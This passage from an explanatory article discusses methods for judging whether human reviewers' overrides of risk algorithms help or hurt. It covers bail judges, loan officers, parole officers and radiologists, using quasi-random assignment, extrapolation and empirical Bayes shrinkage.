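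Negative predictive value is the share of patients left out who did not need the programme. The direct interval for the difference in this value excluded zero in every subgroup except White patients under 65, which suggests that more of the patients left out would have needed help, as a proportion, if the algorithm had decided alone. With separate ranges, the interval excluded zero only for patients aged 65 and over. The direct interval also favoured the physicians on expected cost when missing a sick patient was assigned ten times the cost of enrolling a healthy one.

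The researchers caution that their findings are not a conclusive assessment of the enrolment policies, because the analysis is narrow and synthetic data have limits. The choice of Λ also calls for caution, because if physicians picked the few patients they knew to be sickest, those patients could differ from their lookalikes by much more than a factor of 1.2. The two systems also enrol different numbers of people. The algorithm's cutoff was the 55th percentile of predicted cost, so it would enrol far more than 18% of patients, and the comparison therefore reflects both the choice of cutoff and how patients are ranked.

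### Improvements that hold for every missing outcome

Bounds can sometimes show that an algorithm needs changing even when its performance is uncertain. In their 2026 work on algorithmic frontiers, Liu and colleagues consider an algorithm that decides cases from two groups, such as two ethnic groups. They measure its error rate in each group and the gap between the groups' approval rates. The algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other rule can improve one of these three numbers without worsening another.

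With selective labels, missing outcomes affect the error rates of both the current algorithm and every possible rival. The researchers show that it is enough to check the case most favourable to the current algorithm, in which it was right about every missing outcome. If a rival lowers both groups' error rates in that case without widening the approval gap, it does so whatever the missing outcomes are.

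The lender's lenient overrides could provide this kind of evidence. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 applicants whom the algorithm would refuse have a guarantor. Officers approved 400 of them, and 380 repaid. In the case most favourable to the algorithm, the 100 whom officers refused would all have defaulted. Refusing all 500 would then make 380 errors and approving them all would make 120, so approving applicants with guarantors makes at least 260 fewer errors. If both groups share in the improvement and the approval gap does not widen, the current algorithm is not on the frontier.

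The result gives the two kinds of error equal weight, but at the lender's payoffs, approving all 500 would lose 220 units if the 100 others defaulted. The proof also requires some observed repayments and some observed defaults for every kind of applicant, which excludes people over a debt limit that officers never waive. Liu and colleagues have so far presented no empirical application of the theory.

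### Choosing who should decide

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) uses the marginal sensitivity model to decide which cases to leave to people. Its method learns a router and a decision rule together, as Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues did, but allows for unlogged confounding. It looks for the worst results the algorithm could produce within the limit Λ and chooses the router and rule that do best under them.

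The log shows how people perform on each kind of case, because they made the decisions. The algorithm's performance is uncertain because it would sometimes have decided differently. Guarding against the worst case therefore tends to leave more decisions with people.

Gao and Yin give an example with two equally common types of patient, where the log does not record a patient's type. For the first type, the outcome is worth 2 with treatment and 0 without it. For the second, it is worth 0 with treatment and 1 without it. Doctors recognise the types fairly well, treating 80% of the first and 20% of the second, so the average outcome is worth 1.2.

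The logged average among treated patients is 1.6 because most of them are of the first type. An analyst who assumed no unlogged confounding would conclude that treating everyone beats the doctors' decisions, but treating everyone would achieve only 1.0. With Λ = 4, which matches the doctors' behaviour, the worst case for treating everyone is 1.0, so the method keeps the doctors' decisions. With Λ = 2, the worst case would be 1.33, and the method would wrongly replace those decisions with treating everyone.

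Gao and Yin prove that if the worst-case estimate shows an improvement over the people's own decisions or over a chosen algorithm, the combined system is better than that alternative. The proof requires enough data and a Λ at least as large as its true value.

They tested the method on home equity credit applications and on data from a stroke trial. In both tests, they simulated three decision-makers, one of whom had much more private information than the others. The method worked best with the correct values of Λ, especially when the router could choose among the three decision-makers. With values that were too high, it was less effective but still improved on the baseline of never lending or never treating. In a separate simulation, values that were too low removed the improvement.

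These tests show that the method can use private information when people have it. The researchers created that information themselves, so the tests provide no evidence about how much real loan officers or doctors have.

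## Comparing reviewers who receive similar cases by chance

Sensitivity analysis depends on someone's opinion of how refused applicants differ from approved ones. If the lender assigns applications to officers by rota, it can often measure that difference, because lenient officers approve the kind of applicants strict officers refuse.

Suppose a rota had divided the 2,000 applications in the lender's middle band equally among four officers. The algorithm recommended approving all of them.

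| Officer | Applications | Approved | Defaults among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 350 (70%) | 28 (8.0%) |
| B | 500 | 400 (80%) | 40 (10.0%) |
| C | 500 | 450 (90%) | 58 (12.9%) |
| D | 500 | 500 (100%) | 78 (15.6%) |

The totals match the original log, with 1,700 approvals and 204 defaults. Officer D approved all 500 applicants, and 78 defaulted. The rota gave the other officers similar applicants, so about 78 of each officer's 500 would have defaulted if all had been approved. Of the people A approved, 28 defaulted, so about 50 of the 150 people A refused would have defaulted. The same subtraction gives about 38 of B's 100 refusals and about 20 of C's 50.

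In total, about 108 of the 300 refused applicants (36%) would have defaulted, compared with 36 (12%) in the adjusted estimate. The harsh overrides in this band were therefore worth 6 × 108 − 300 = +348 units, compared with −84 under the adjusted estimate. The figure of 108 has a standard error of about 28, mainly because it depends on one officer's 500 cases, but it is well above 36.

This calculation is valid whatever private information the officers use. It requires only that which officer gets an application is unrelated to how that application would turn out. Economists call a variable like the rota an instrument because it changes the decision without otherwise affecting the outcome.

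The rota helps even if no officer approves everyone. Without officer D, the lender would still know from C's cases that 58 of 500 applicants defaulted and that the outcomes of 50 were missing. Between 58 and 108 of any officer's 500 applicants would therefore default if approved. Of the 150 people A refused, between 30 and 80 would have defaulted. Without the rota, the lender would know only that the number was between 0 and 150. A's refusals made money if at least 25 of these people would have defaulted, so, ignoring sampling error, they were profitable even if only 30 would have.

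### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues used this idea in their 2017 paper on selective labels to compare an algorithm with human judges, and called the procedure contraction. In 2018, Kleinberg and colleagues applied it to bail decisions in New York City. The procedure has four steps.

1. Take the cases of the most lenient reviewer.
2. Rank the cases that this reviewer approved by the algorithm's risk score.
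3. Remove the riskiest until the share approved matches that of a stricter reviewer.
4. Compare the bad outcomes among the remaining cases with those among the stricter reviewer's approvals.

Every remaining case has a known outcome, because the lenient reviewer approved it. To compare the algorithm with officer A, the lender would remove D's 150 worst-scoring borrowers. If 42 of the remaining 350 had defaulted, the algorithm would have approved 14 more defaulters than A at the same approval rate.

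Contraction can only evaluate approval rates at or below the most lenient reviewer's. It is also inexact when that reviewer refuses some people. If C were the most lenient officer, the lender would start from C's 450 approvals and remove 100. The 50 people C refused would stay refused even if the algorithm rated them safe. Since 20 of them would have defaulted, the algorithm's measured performance would partly reflect C's judgement.

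### Instruments and extrapolation

A standard instrumental-variable analysis compares officers with different approval rates. C approved 50 more people than B and had 18 more defaults, which suggests that 36% of the additional borrowers defaulted. That is far above the break-even rate of one in six, so C should have been as strict as B.

This interpretation requires monotonicity, meaning that C would approve everyone B would approve. Suppose another officer, E, approved 400 of 500 similar applicants at random, and 62 defaulted. C approved 50 more people than E and had 4 fewer defaults, so the same calculation gives an impossible default rate of −8%. This happens because C and E differ in skill as well as leniency. Monotonicity is therefore a poor assumption when studying whether some reviewers override better than others.

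Extrapolation does not require officers to be equally skilled at choosing applicants, because skill makes no difference when an officer approves everyone. The default rate is then the average for all applicants. An analyst can estimate that average by plotting each officer's default rate against their approval rate and extending the line to 100% approval. A straight line through officers A, B and C gives a default rate of 15.2%, close to officer D's actual 15.6%.

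Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the quasi-random assignment of New York judges to estimate average misconduct risk by race. They attribute two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to disparate impact, meaning that white and Black defendants with the same risk had different chances of release. Angelova and colleagues adapted the approach to measure overrides of an algorithm.

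### Bail judges on a rota

The 37,855 bail cases come from a mid-Atlantic court that runs around the clock, where about 60 judges take turns. Defendants arrested at the same time and place see whichever judge is on duty. Because different judges tend to cover nights and weekends, the researchers adjust for the shift and period.

The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes. The 62 judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%.

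The researchers choose a cutoff on the detailed risk score and consider only defendants at or below it. For each judge, they calculate the share of these defendants released and the share of those released who missed court or were rearrested. They then fit a line through the 62 points, one for each judge, and extend it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone at or below the cutoff.

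In the second step, they repeat this for cutoffs that would release between 69% and 100% of all defendants. The table shows some of the results.

| Share of all defendants the algorithm would release | Estimated misconduct rate among them | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 69.4% | 11.5% | 0.7 |
| 79.9% | 13.0% | 0.8 |
| 84.5% (the tool's own cutoff) | 13.8% | 0.8 |
| 92.1% | 14.2% | 0.8 |
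| 100% | 14.7% | 1.0 |

Joining these estimates with straight lines gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate. The third step subtracts that rate from the judge's own, corrects for noise in the individual estimates, and calculates the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

On average, discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points at the judges' existing release rates (standard error 0.5). By the same comparison, an estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of defendants at random. The more detailed figures here come from the 2023 working paper. The article published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 gives the same 90% and 10%, and also concludes that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

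Quasi-random assignment makes these data much more informative. Worst-case bounds alone would only place the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm between 0% and 98%.

The figures also permit a rough comparison with the recommendations as issued. If the judges had followed every recommendation, they would have released 84.5% of defendants, and about 11.7 of every 100 defendants would have missed court or been rearrested. In fact they released 82.8%, and about 13.2 of every 100 did so. On these estimates, the overrides increased both detention and misconduct, so their value is negative however one weighs the two errors. (The standard error of the 11.7 is about 0.7.)

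### Whether the caseloads were comparable

Within shifts, the judges' leniency was almost unrelated to the recorded characteristics of their defendants. A joint test gave a p-value of 0.28, which is consistent with chance assignment. For defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, the p-value was 0.06, and homeless defendants in this group saw slightly stricter judges, whose release rates were only 0.3 percentage points lower. This test can't rule out differences in unrecorded characteristics, but the researchers could check more characteristics than usual because they had coded the reports.

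The lender's rota would fail this requirement if a manager quietly passed difficult applications to the most experienced officer. Those applicants would be riskier than the rest, which would make the officer look worse.

The comparison also requires that judges affect misconduct only through the decision to release. This is doubtful here because judges can attach conditions to release. The judges who did better were 9.3 percentage points more likely than the others to order drug or alcohol treatment and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. If these conditions prevent missed hearings or new offences, a judge who orders them will seem good at choosing whom to release. Angelova and colleagues mention the conditions as a possible reason for these judges' success. If they are the reason, a court could follow the algorithm on release and still let judges set the conditions.

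### Whether the line ends in the right place

Extrapolation allows reviewers to differ in skill, but it can mislead if the more lenient reviewers are also more skilled. Suppose officers A and B had chosen at random, so that 15.6% of their borrowers defaulted, while C chose well and had a default rate of 12.9%. A line fitted to these three points gives a default rate of 12.0% at full approval, but the true average is 15.6%.

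The court data show signs of a similar problem. The line fitted to judges' misconduct rates slopes slightly downward as their release rates rise, so its estimate for all defendants is 14.7%, below the 15.9% observed among those released. Taken at face value, these figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if released. A more flexible line puts the rate for all defendants at 13.5%, which implies about 2% for those detained. Yet the rate was 29% among high-risk defendants whom judges released against the recommendation.

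Either the judges detained unusually safe people or the extrapolated lines end too low. The 9% estimate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so sampling error may partly explain this result. Angelova and colleagues report that the more skilled judges are spread evenly across release rates, which is reassuring, but they used the extrapolated lines to identify those judges.

This problem affects the comparison with the algorithm less than the comparison with random release. Random release has the average risk of the entire caseload, so estimating it requires extrapolating to people whom nearly every judge would detain. The algorithm releases people with lower risk scores, and at those scores at least one judge generally releases everyone. When the researchers extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and placed worst-case bounds on the rest, between 87%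 and 90% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

The table shows how the two results change under other choices.

| Analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| More flexible line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shifts | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Misconduct weighted by social cost | 91% | 80% |
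| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |

In every row, most judges do worse than the algorithm. The claim that most also do worse than chance does not hold in every row, and its standard errors are roughly 12 to 16 points, so it should carry much less weight in a decision about whether to restrict overrides.

The estimate of how much misconduct the court could avoid refers to the rate among people released, which can fall even as more defendants miss court or are rearrested. Angelova and colleagues point out that the court could release everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, and have a lower misconduct rate than it does now. The number who miss court or are rearrested would still rise, from about 13.2 to 14.7 per 100 defendants.

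### Other aims and coarse scores

Under the same-rate measure, a judge with different aims can appear to lack skill. Judges may care more about some kinds of misconduct than others, so the table includes rows for missed court dates, new arrests and social cost. More than 90% of the judges whom the main analysis rated as likely to do worse than the algorithm also did worse on social cost.

Judges might also accept more misconduct in return for fairer decisions, so the researchers measured the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, so accuracy and fairness did not generally conflict.

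The researchers repeated the analysis by race, age, education and severity of charge to look for illegitimate or unstated preferences. At least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group, which is evidence against judges simply favouring one of these groups. The analysis would not detect a judge who is lenient towards parents of young children, because such parents may appear in every group.

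Another objection is that the algorithm's release rate rarely matches a judge's exactly, because its scores are whole numbers and the rate jumps at each cutoff. The main analysis interpolates linearly between scores. If the most and least favourable steps are used instead, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm is still between 88% and 92%. A more sophisticated algorithm built from the same inputs lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points on average, and 95% of judges did worse than it.

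### What the better judges did differently

For this part of the study, Angelova and colleagues classed 19 judges as "high-skill" because each had an estimated chance of more than 10% of beating the algorithm. This group is larger than the estimated 10% of judges who actually beat it, because individual judges' results are noisy. The high-skill judges' misconduct rates averaged 1.5 points below the algorithm's at the same release rates, while those of the other 43 judges averaged 3.5 points above.

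Experience, sex, race, party registration and a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, with a standard error of 12.

The researchers tested whether the groups differed in how well they used the algorithm's inputs. They modeled each group's release decisions from those inputs and estimated the misconduct rates that the predicted decisions would produce. These rates were nearly identical across the groups. The better judges' actual decisions had better results than their predicted ones, while the other judges' actual decisions had worse results. The difference between the groups therefore probably comes from how they used private information, or from something else the inputs leave out, such as release conditions.

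Among defendants with similar scores and records, the weaker judges were 9.1 points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, compared with 3.3 points for the better judges. The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to a missing telephone number. According to the researchers, neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well.

The researchers also found that after judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. This happened even though such a case provides little information about the next defendant, and the judge hearing it was usually not the one who had released the person. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and hardly changed among the better ones, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant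 (p = 0.064). The additional detentions were concentrated among defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct among those released did not noticeably fall.

In a survey that 28 judges completed, the better judges reported giving less weight to race and more to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting cash bail. These answers suggest ideas for training and for new inputs to the algorithm, but with so few judges, they are weak evidence that either would work.

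### A test that allows for different aims

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) uses similar variation between judges but does not assume that they all have the same preferences. The test checks whether any preferences of a permitted kind, combined with any private information, could justify a judge's decisions. If not, the judge is making systematic prediction mistakes.

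Suppose a judge's preferences may depend on a defendant's race and age but on nothing else. Among defendants of the same race and age, a judge who predicts accurately then releases those whose risk is below some threshold and detains those above it. Whatever private information the judge has, the average risk must be at or below the threshold in any group the judge releases and at or above it in any group the judge detains.

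Suppose 30% of the defendants whom the judge released from a high-risk group missed court, while at most 20% of those detained from a low-risk group would have missed it. No single risk threshold fits both rates, so the judge has ranked some defendants' risk wrongly. The 20% limit comes from the cases of more lenient judges, just as C's cases showed that at most 80 of A's 150 refused applicants would have defaulted.

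Rambachan (2022), an earlier draft with the same title, shows that the test is uninformative without two restrictions. If every recorded characteristic can affect a judge's preferences, some set of preferences will explain any pattern of decisions. If the missing outcomes can take any value, private information will also explain any pattern of decisions.

In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) study the 25 busiest judges between November 2008 and November 2013, who decided 243,118 cases. A model trained on other judges' cases sorts defendants into ten groups by predicted risk of missing court. To get the upper limits for detained defendants, the researchers use the most lenient fifth of judges and compare cases from the same courtroom, shift, day of the week, month and year.

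At least 20% of the 25 judges made systematic mistakes, treating predictably safe and predictably risky defendants too much alike. The result held whether the judges' preferences were assumed to be the same for all defendants or allowed to vary by race, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony.

A failed test can also mean that the researcher has excluded a preference the judge holds. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which their data do not record. If married defendants were more likely to miss court and judges were also more reluctant to detain them, accurate judges could fail the test.

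The 20% is compatible with the 90% from the other city because the two figures measure different things. The 20% is a lower bound on the share of judges whose decisions no permitted preferences could explain, while the 90% is an estimate of the share who do worse than a particular algorithm at one defined task. A judge can pass the New York test because the bounds are too wide to reveal a mistake. The test also does not use a recommendation, so it measures judges' predictions in general rather than their overrides.

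Rambachan presents the test as an improvement on the earlier New York study by Kleinberg and colleagues, which pooled the judges' decisions. According to Rambachan, that study's conclusions about decision-making require assuming that all judges have the same preferences and private information, and that their preferences do not depend on the defendant's characteristics. Testing each judge separately avoids these assumptions.

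The draft then estimates how welfare, defined as a weighted combination of missed court dates and detention, would change if a statistical rule replaced the judges who failed the test. Replacing them only for defendants at the extremes of predicted risk, where the mistakes occurred, did at least as well as the existing system and improved worst-case welfare by up to 20%. Replacing all of their decisions could reduce worst-case welfare by up to 25%, depending on the weights. Even judges who make clear mistakes may therefore be worth keeping for some cases, which supports restricting overrides by type of case.

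### Parole officers in Georgia

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studies overrides of a tool that recommends how closely to supervise people on parole. The tool recommends standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialized supervision for 9 or 10. A harsh override here means closer supervision than the tool recommended. The paper covers releases from Georgia prisons between 2013 and 2015.

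The researchers limit the sample to 8,352 people with scores next to a boundary (5, 6, 8 or 9), of whom 1,254 received harsh overrides and 941 received lenient ones. People given harsh overrides were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested again within three years than those whose officers followed the tool. Lenient overrides made no significant difference to rearrest.

The paper attributes these differences to the overrides, citing the random assignment of parole officers. But its regressions compare people who received overrides with people who did not, rather than people assigned to different officers. Officers choose whom to override, and being close to a score boundary does not make that choice random. The estimates are therefore adjusted comparisons, which measure the effect of overrides only if no unlogged factor influenced both the officer's choice and the outcome.

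That assumption looks weak here. The people given harsh overrides were slightly older and had more violent convictions, but fewer past arrests for felonies, misdemeanours, property offences and drugs. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers pick riskier people for closer supervision, so the true benefit may be larger than the estimate. But the bias could go the other way, because people with fewer past arrests are likely to have fewer future ones. The smallest estimate, 5 points, also adjusts for supervision activities, some of which may result from the override.

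If officers really were assigned at random, an analyst could compare people with the same score whose officers had different rates of harsh overrides. Arrests are recorded for everyone, whatever their level of supervision, so selective labels would not be a problem. The comparison would show the effect of getting an officer who overrides more often, but it would not isolate the effect of the override, because the same officer also supervises the person, and officers who override more may supervise differently.

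## Measuring the override skill of individual reviewers

If about 10% of bail judges outperform the algorithm when they override it, a court will want to know which ones. But luck would largely determine who came top and bottom if the court ranked judges by their rate of bad outcomes minus the algorithm's at the same approval rate, because most reviewers handle too few cases.

A judge with 100 cases, the minimum for inclusion in the bail study, would release about 83 defendants. At the overall misconduct rate of 15.9%, the standard error of that judge's misconduct rate would be about 4 percentage points. The average judge had about 610 cases, which reduces the standard error to about 1.6 points before any adjustment for shifts.

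Suppose a court has 60 reviewers, and the estimate of each one's skill has a standard error of 4 points. On average they do 2.4 points worse than the algorithm, as in the bail study, and their true differences from it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The raw estimates then have a variance of 20, of which 4 comes from skill and 16 from noise. The reviewer with the highest raw estimate would typically appear to be about 8 points better than the algorithm, but a reviewer with that estimate is, on average, 0.3 points worse than it.

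### Estimating one reviewer's skill

Shrinkage pulls each raw estimate towards the group average, and pulls noisier estimates further. Let θ be a reviewer's true difference from the algorithm, with positive values meaning worse. Let θ̂ be the raw estimate and s its standard error, and let μ and τ be the mean and standard deviation of θ across reviewers. If skill and noise are both normal, Bayes' rule gives the log of the probability density of θ, apart from a constant, as

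−(θ̂ − θ)²/(2s²) − (θ − μ)²/(2τ²)

The first term measures how well a value of θ fits the reviewer's own record, and the second measures how common that value is among reviewers. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best estimate,

θ* = λθ̂ + (1 − λ)μ, where λ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

The remaining uncertainty is also normal, with variance τ²(1 − λ).

The method is called empirical Bayes because the analyst estimates μ and τ from the reviewers themselves. The analyst estimates μ as the average of the raw estimates, and τ² as their variance minus their average squared standard error, which is 20 − 16 = 4 here. Hull and Kolesár note in *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) that this subtraction can produce a negative number. With 60 reviewers and raw estimates this noisy, the estimate of 4 has a standard error of about 3.7, so the court would hardly know whether its reviewers differed at all.

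Suppose one reviewer's raw estimate is 3 points better than the algorithm. The weight on that estimate, λ, is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2, so the shrunken estimate is 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 2.4, or about 1.3 points worse than the algorithm. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points around the shrunken estimate, there is a 23% chance that the reviewer is truly better than the algorithm. The chance would be 11.5% for a reviewer with no record.

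The same raw result means much more when it comes from a longer record.

| Standard error | Released cases needed, roughly | Weight on own record (λ) | Shrunken estimate | Chance of truly beating the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 80 | 0.2 | 1.3 worse | 23% |
| 2 points | 330 | 0.5 | 0.3 better | 58% |
| 1 point | 1,340 | 0.8 | 1.9 better | 98% |

Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average but makes some of them less accurate. Hull and Kolesár show that it increases the expected squared error for any reviewer whose true skill is more than √(2 + s²/τ²) standard deviations from the mean. In the example, that includes any reviewer who is truly more than 2.5 points better than the algorithm. Such reviewers are rare, but they are the ones the court most wants to find.

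This reviewer's shrunken estimate gives four fifths of its weight to the group average. So a reviewer who asks how they personally have done should get the raw estimate and its 95% interval, which here runs from about 11 points better to 5 points worse.

### Estimating the share who beat the algorithm

Counting the reviewers whose estimates are better than the algorithm gives the wrong share of reviewers who beat it, with or without shrinkage. In the example, the true share is 11.5%. About 30% of raw estimates would beat the algorithm, because noise spreads them out, but only 0.4% of shrunken estimates would, because shrinkage bunches them together. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Hull and Kolesár's data on elementary schools in Charlotte, North Carolina. The standard deviation of the schools' effects on test scores was 0.121 for raw estimates and 0.097 for shrunken ones, compared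 with an estimated 0.109 for the true effects.

Bonhomme and Weidner (2019), in *Posterior Average Effects*, instead calculate the probability for each person and average the probabilities:

share = (1/J) × Σ Φ(−θ*ⱼ / (τ√(1 − λⱼ)))

J is the number of reviewers and Φ is the normal distribution function. The reviewer above contributes 0.23 to the sum, rather than 0 or 1. Across the 60 reviewers, the average would be about 11.5%, apart from sampling error.

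If skill is normally distributed, the analyst could get the same answer directly from μ and τ. Averaging the probabilities has the advantage of also using the shape of the data. Bonhomme and Weidner prove that, for small departures from the assumed distribution, their method has the smallest worst-case error among a broad class of estimators. For larger departures, its worst-case error is at most twice the minimum.

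That guarantee helps little when the data are very noisy. Suppose 20% of reviewers beat the algorithm by 1.6 points and the rest trail it by 3.4 points, which gives the same mean and standard deviation as before. With standard errors of 4 points, the method would still give about 11.5%. With standard errors of 1 point it would give about 15%, and with 0.5 points nearly 20%.

Angelova and colleagues used this method to estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm, and a more flexible model of the distribution of skill gave very similar results. They report shares of judges because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how each one performs. Averaging over 62 judges cancels much of that noise, and the 90% estimate has a standard error of 6 percentage points.

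### Choosing whom to trust with overrides

A court that wants to give override rights to one person can choose that person in several ways. The table uses the same group as before, with three reviewers who have different caseloads. The p-value is from a test of whether the reviewer differs from the algorithm.

| Reviewer | Raw estimate | Standard error | p-value | Shrunken estimate | Chance of beating the algorithm |
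|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3.0 better | 4.0 | 0.45 | 1.3 worse | 23% |
| G | 2.3 better | 1.2 | 0.055 | 1.1 better | 85% |
| H | 1.0 better | 0.5 | 0.046 | 0.8 better | 95% |

Ranking by raw estimate puts F first, although F has the least evidence. Ranking by p-value puts H first, because H's long record gives a small advantage a low p-value. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (2025) describes both tendencies and notes that empirical Bayes rankings are less prone to them. G is the best choice if the court wants the largest expected improvement, and H is the best choice if it mainly wants to avoid trusting someone who does harm.

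The probabilities also give the expected share of mistakes in a set of choices. If the court trusts both G and H, that share is the average of 15% and 5%, or 10%. *Invidious Comparisons* (2020) develops this link between selecting people and testing many hypotheses at once.

Reviewer F would qualify for the bail study's "high-skill" group, which required only a 10% chance. That cutoff may be adequate for comparing two groups' habits, but a court should not use it to decide who may override the algorithm.

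Angelova and colleagues tested whether apparent skill lasts by using the first half of each judge's cases to predict performance in the second half. Among 54 judges with enough cases, a 1-point difference predicted from the first half corresponded to an actual difference of 0.69 points in the second, so the judges seem to differ in skill. The figure would be 1 if skill were stable and the predictions well calibrated. With a standard error of 0.27, the estimate is compatible with 1, but also with skill that fades considerably.

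Ranking every reviewer requires more evidence than choosing a few. The software package *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) calculates a range of plausible ranks for each unit and a set of units that could be among the best. Reviewers can also be sorted into broad grades. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 US employers on racial bias in their responses to job applications. They used four grades and limited to 5% the chance of putting a random pair of firms in the wrong order. The grades still explained nearly half the variation between firms.

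Finding the best reviewers may not help much. In the example, replacing everyone's decisions with the algorithm's at the same approval rates would lower the rate of bad outcomes by 2.4 percentage points on average. If the court knew exactly which reviewers beat the algorithm and exempted them, the rate would fall by only another 0.11 points. Unless reviewers differ much more than they do in this example, I would look first for the kinds of case in which overrides help.

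### Caseload, skewed skill and case mix

The formula pulls every reviewer's estimate towards the same average, which is wrong if skill is related to caseload. In the bail court, the judges on night and weekend shifts were senior judges or came from nearby courts, so judges with few cases might be less practised than the rest, or more experienced. If reviewers with small caseloads average 4 points worse than the algorithm, F's chance of beating it falls from 23% to 7%. If they average only 1 point worse, F's chance rises to 46%.

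*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) lets the mean and spread of skill vary with the standard error. Hull and Kolesár found that Charlotte middle schools with noisier estimates tended to be less effective. Allowing for this reduced the estimated spread of true school effects from 0.143 to about 0.09.

Uncertainty intervals are more sensitive to the normal assumption than the shrunken estimates are. The usual 95% interval for reviewer F runs from 2.2 points better than the algorithm to 4.8 points worse. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, warn that such intervals can contain the true value much less often than 95% of the time if skill is not normally distributed. Their robust intervals keep the same centre but adjust the width to allow for non-normal skill. The 95% coverage is guaranteed on average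 across the group, but not for any particular reviewer.

Shrinkage cannot correct the bias that arises when reviewers handle different mixes of cases, and a longer record makes the biased estimate look more certain. Differences in case mix also inflate the estimated spread of skill, which leads to too little shrinkage. If case mix alone varied between reviewers with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the court would estimate the spread of skill at 2.5 points instead of 2. Publishing the results may make the bias worse, because reviewers could start avoiding difficult cases, as some hospitals turned away sicker patients when their rankings became public.

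### Separating skill from thresholds

The same-rate measure is better suited to comparing a reviewer with the algorithm than to comparing reviewers with each other. Being 2 points worse than the algorithm at a 70% approval rate may reflect a different level of skill from being 2 points worse at 95%. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separates radiologists' skill at diagnosing pneumonia from their preferred thresholds. It uses 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration, where radiologists receive patients roughly at random.

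These data also have selective labels, because doctors often cannot tell whether a patient had pneumonia once the patient has taken antibiotics. The data do include missed cases, defined as patients who go home without a diagnosis and return with pneumonia within ten days.

Suppose four radiologists each see 1,000 similar patients.

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Missed cases | Compared with K |
|---|---|---|---|
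| K | 90 | 10 | |
| L | 120 | 15 | Less skilled |
| M | 70 | 35 | Less skilled |
| N | 70 | 20 | Could be equally skilled |

L diagnoses more people than K but still misses more cases, which a lower threshold cannot explain. M makes 20 fewer diagnoses than K, which could explain at most 20 extra misses, but M has 25. N's 10 extra misses might come entirely from a stricter threshold. These comparisons assume that any two radiologists can be ranked by skill, but they do not require knowing how many diagnosed patients were ill.

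In the data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases, so differences in threshold alone cannot explain the results. Patients were not perfectly balanced across radiologists, but the pattern was stronger in the 44 of 104 hospital stations where patients' ages were balanced.

To measure skill and preferences separately, the researchers add a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and makes a diagnosis if the signal is above a threshold. Skill is the correlation between the signal and the condition. It averages 0.85 and ranges from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The threshold depends on skill and on how many times worse the radiologist considers a missed case than a false alarm, which averages 6.7 and ranges from 5.6 to 7.9. These estimates depend on the assumption that the signal and the condition are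 jointly normal.

In the model, giving all radiologists the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in miss rates by 78%. Giving them the same preferences would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on miss rates. Less skilled radiologists tend to diagnose more because they are less sure who is ill and missing a case is harmful. Forcing everyone to use the same diagnostic threshold would therefore make results worse overall.

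The finding matters for organisations that want to cap everyone's override rate, although no algorithm gave recommendations in this study. A loan officer who is poor at spotting defaulters may sensibly refuse more people when a default costs five times what a repaid loan earns. A cap would make this officer approve more loans without improving their ability to spot defaulters.

### Using the estimates to manage reviewers

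Shrunken estimates are good enough to decide whom to train, because a mistake wastes only a few hours. They can also help decide whose overrides need a second reviewer. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, pairing radiologists at random and combining their signals closed 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. The researchers consider this an upper bound, because two people looking at the same X-ray may make the same mistake.

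An organisation can reasonably use the estimates to limit reviewers' override rights in some kinds of case, provided it can reverse those limits. It should keep recording what the restricted reviewers would have decided, or it will have no new evidence about whether they have improved.

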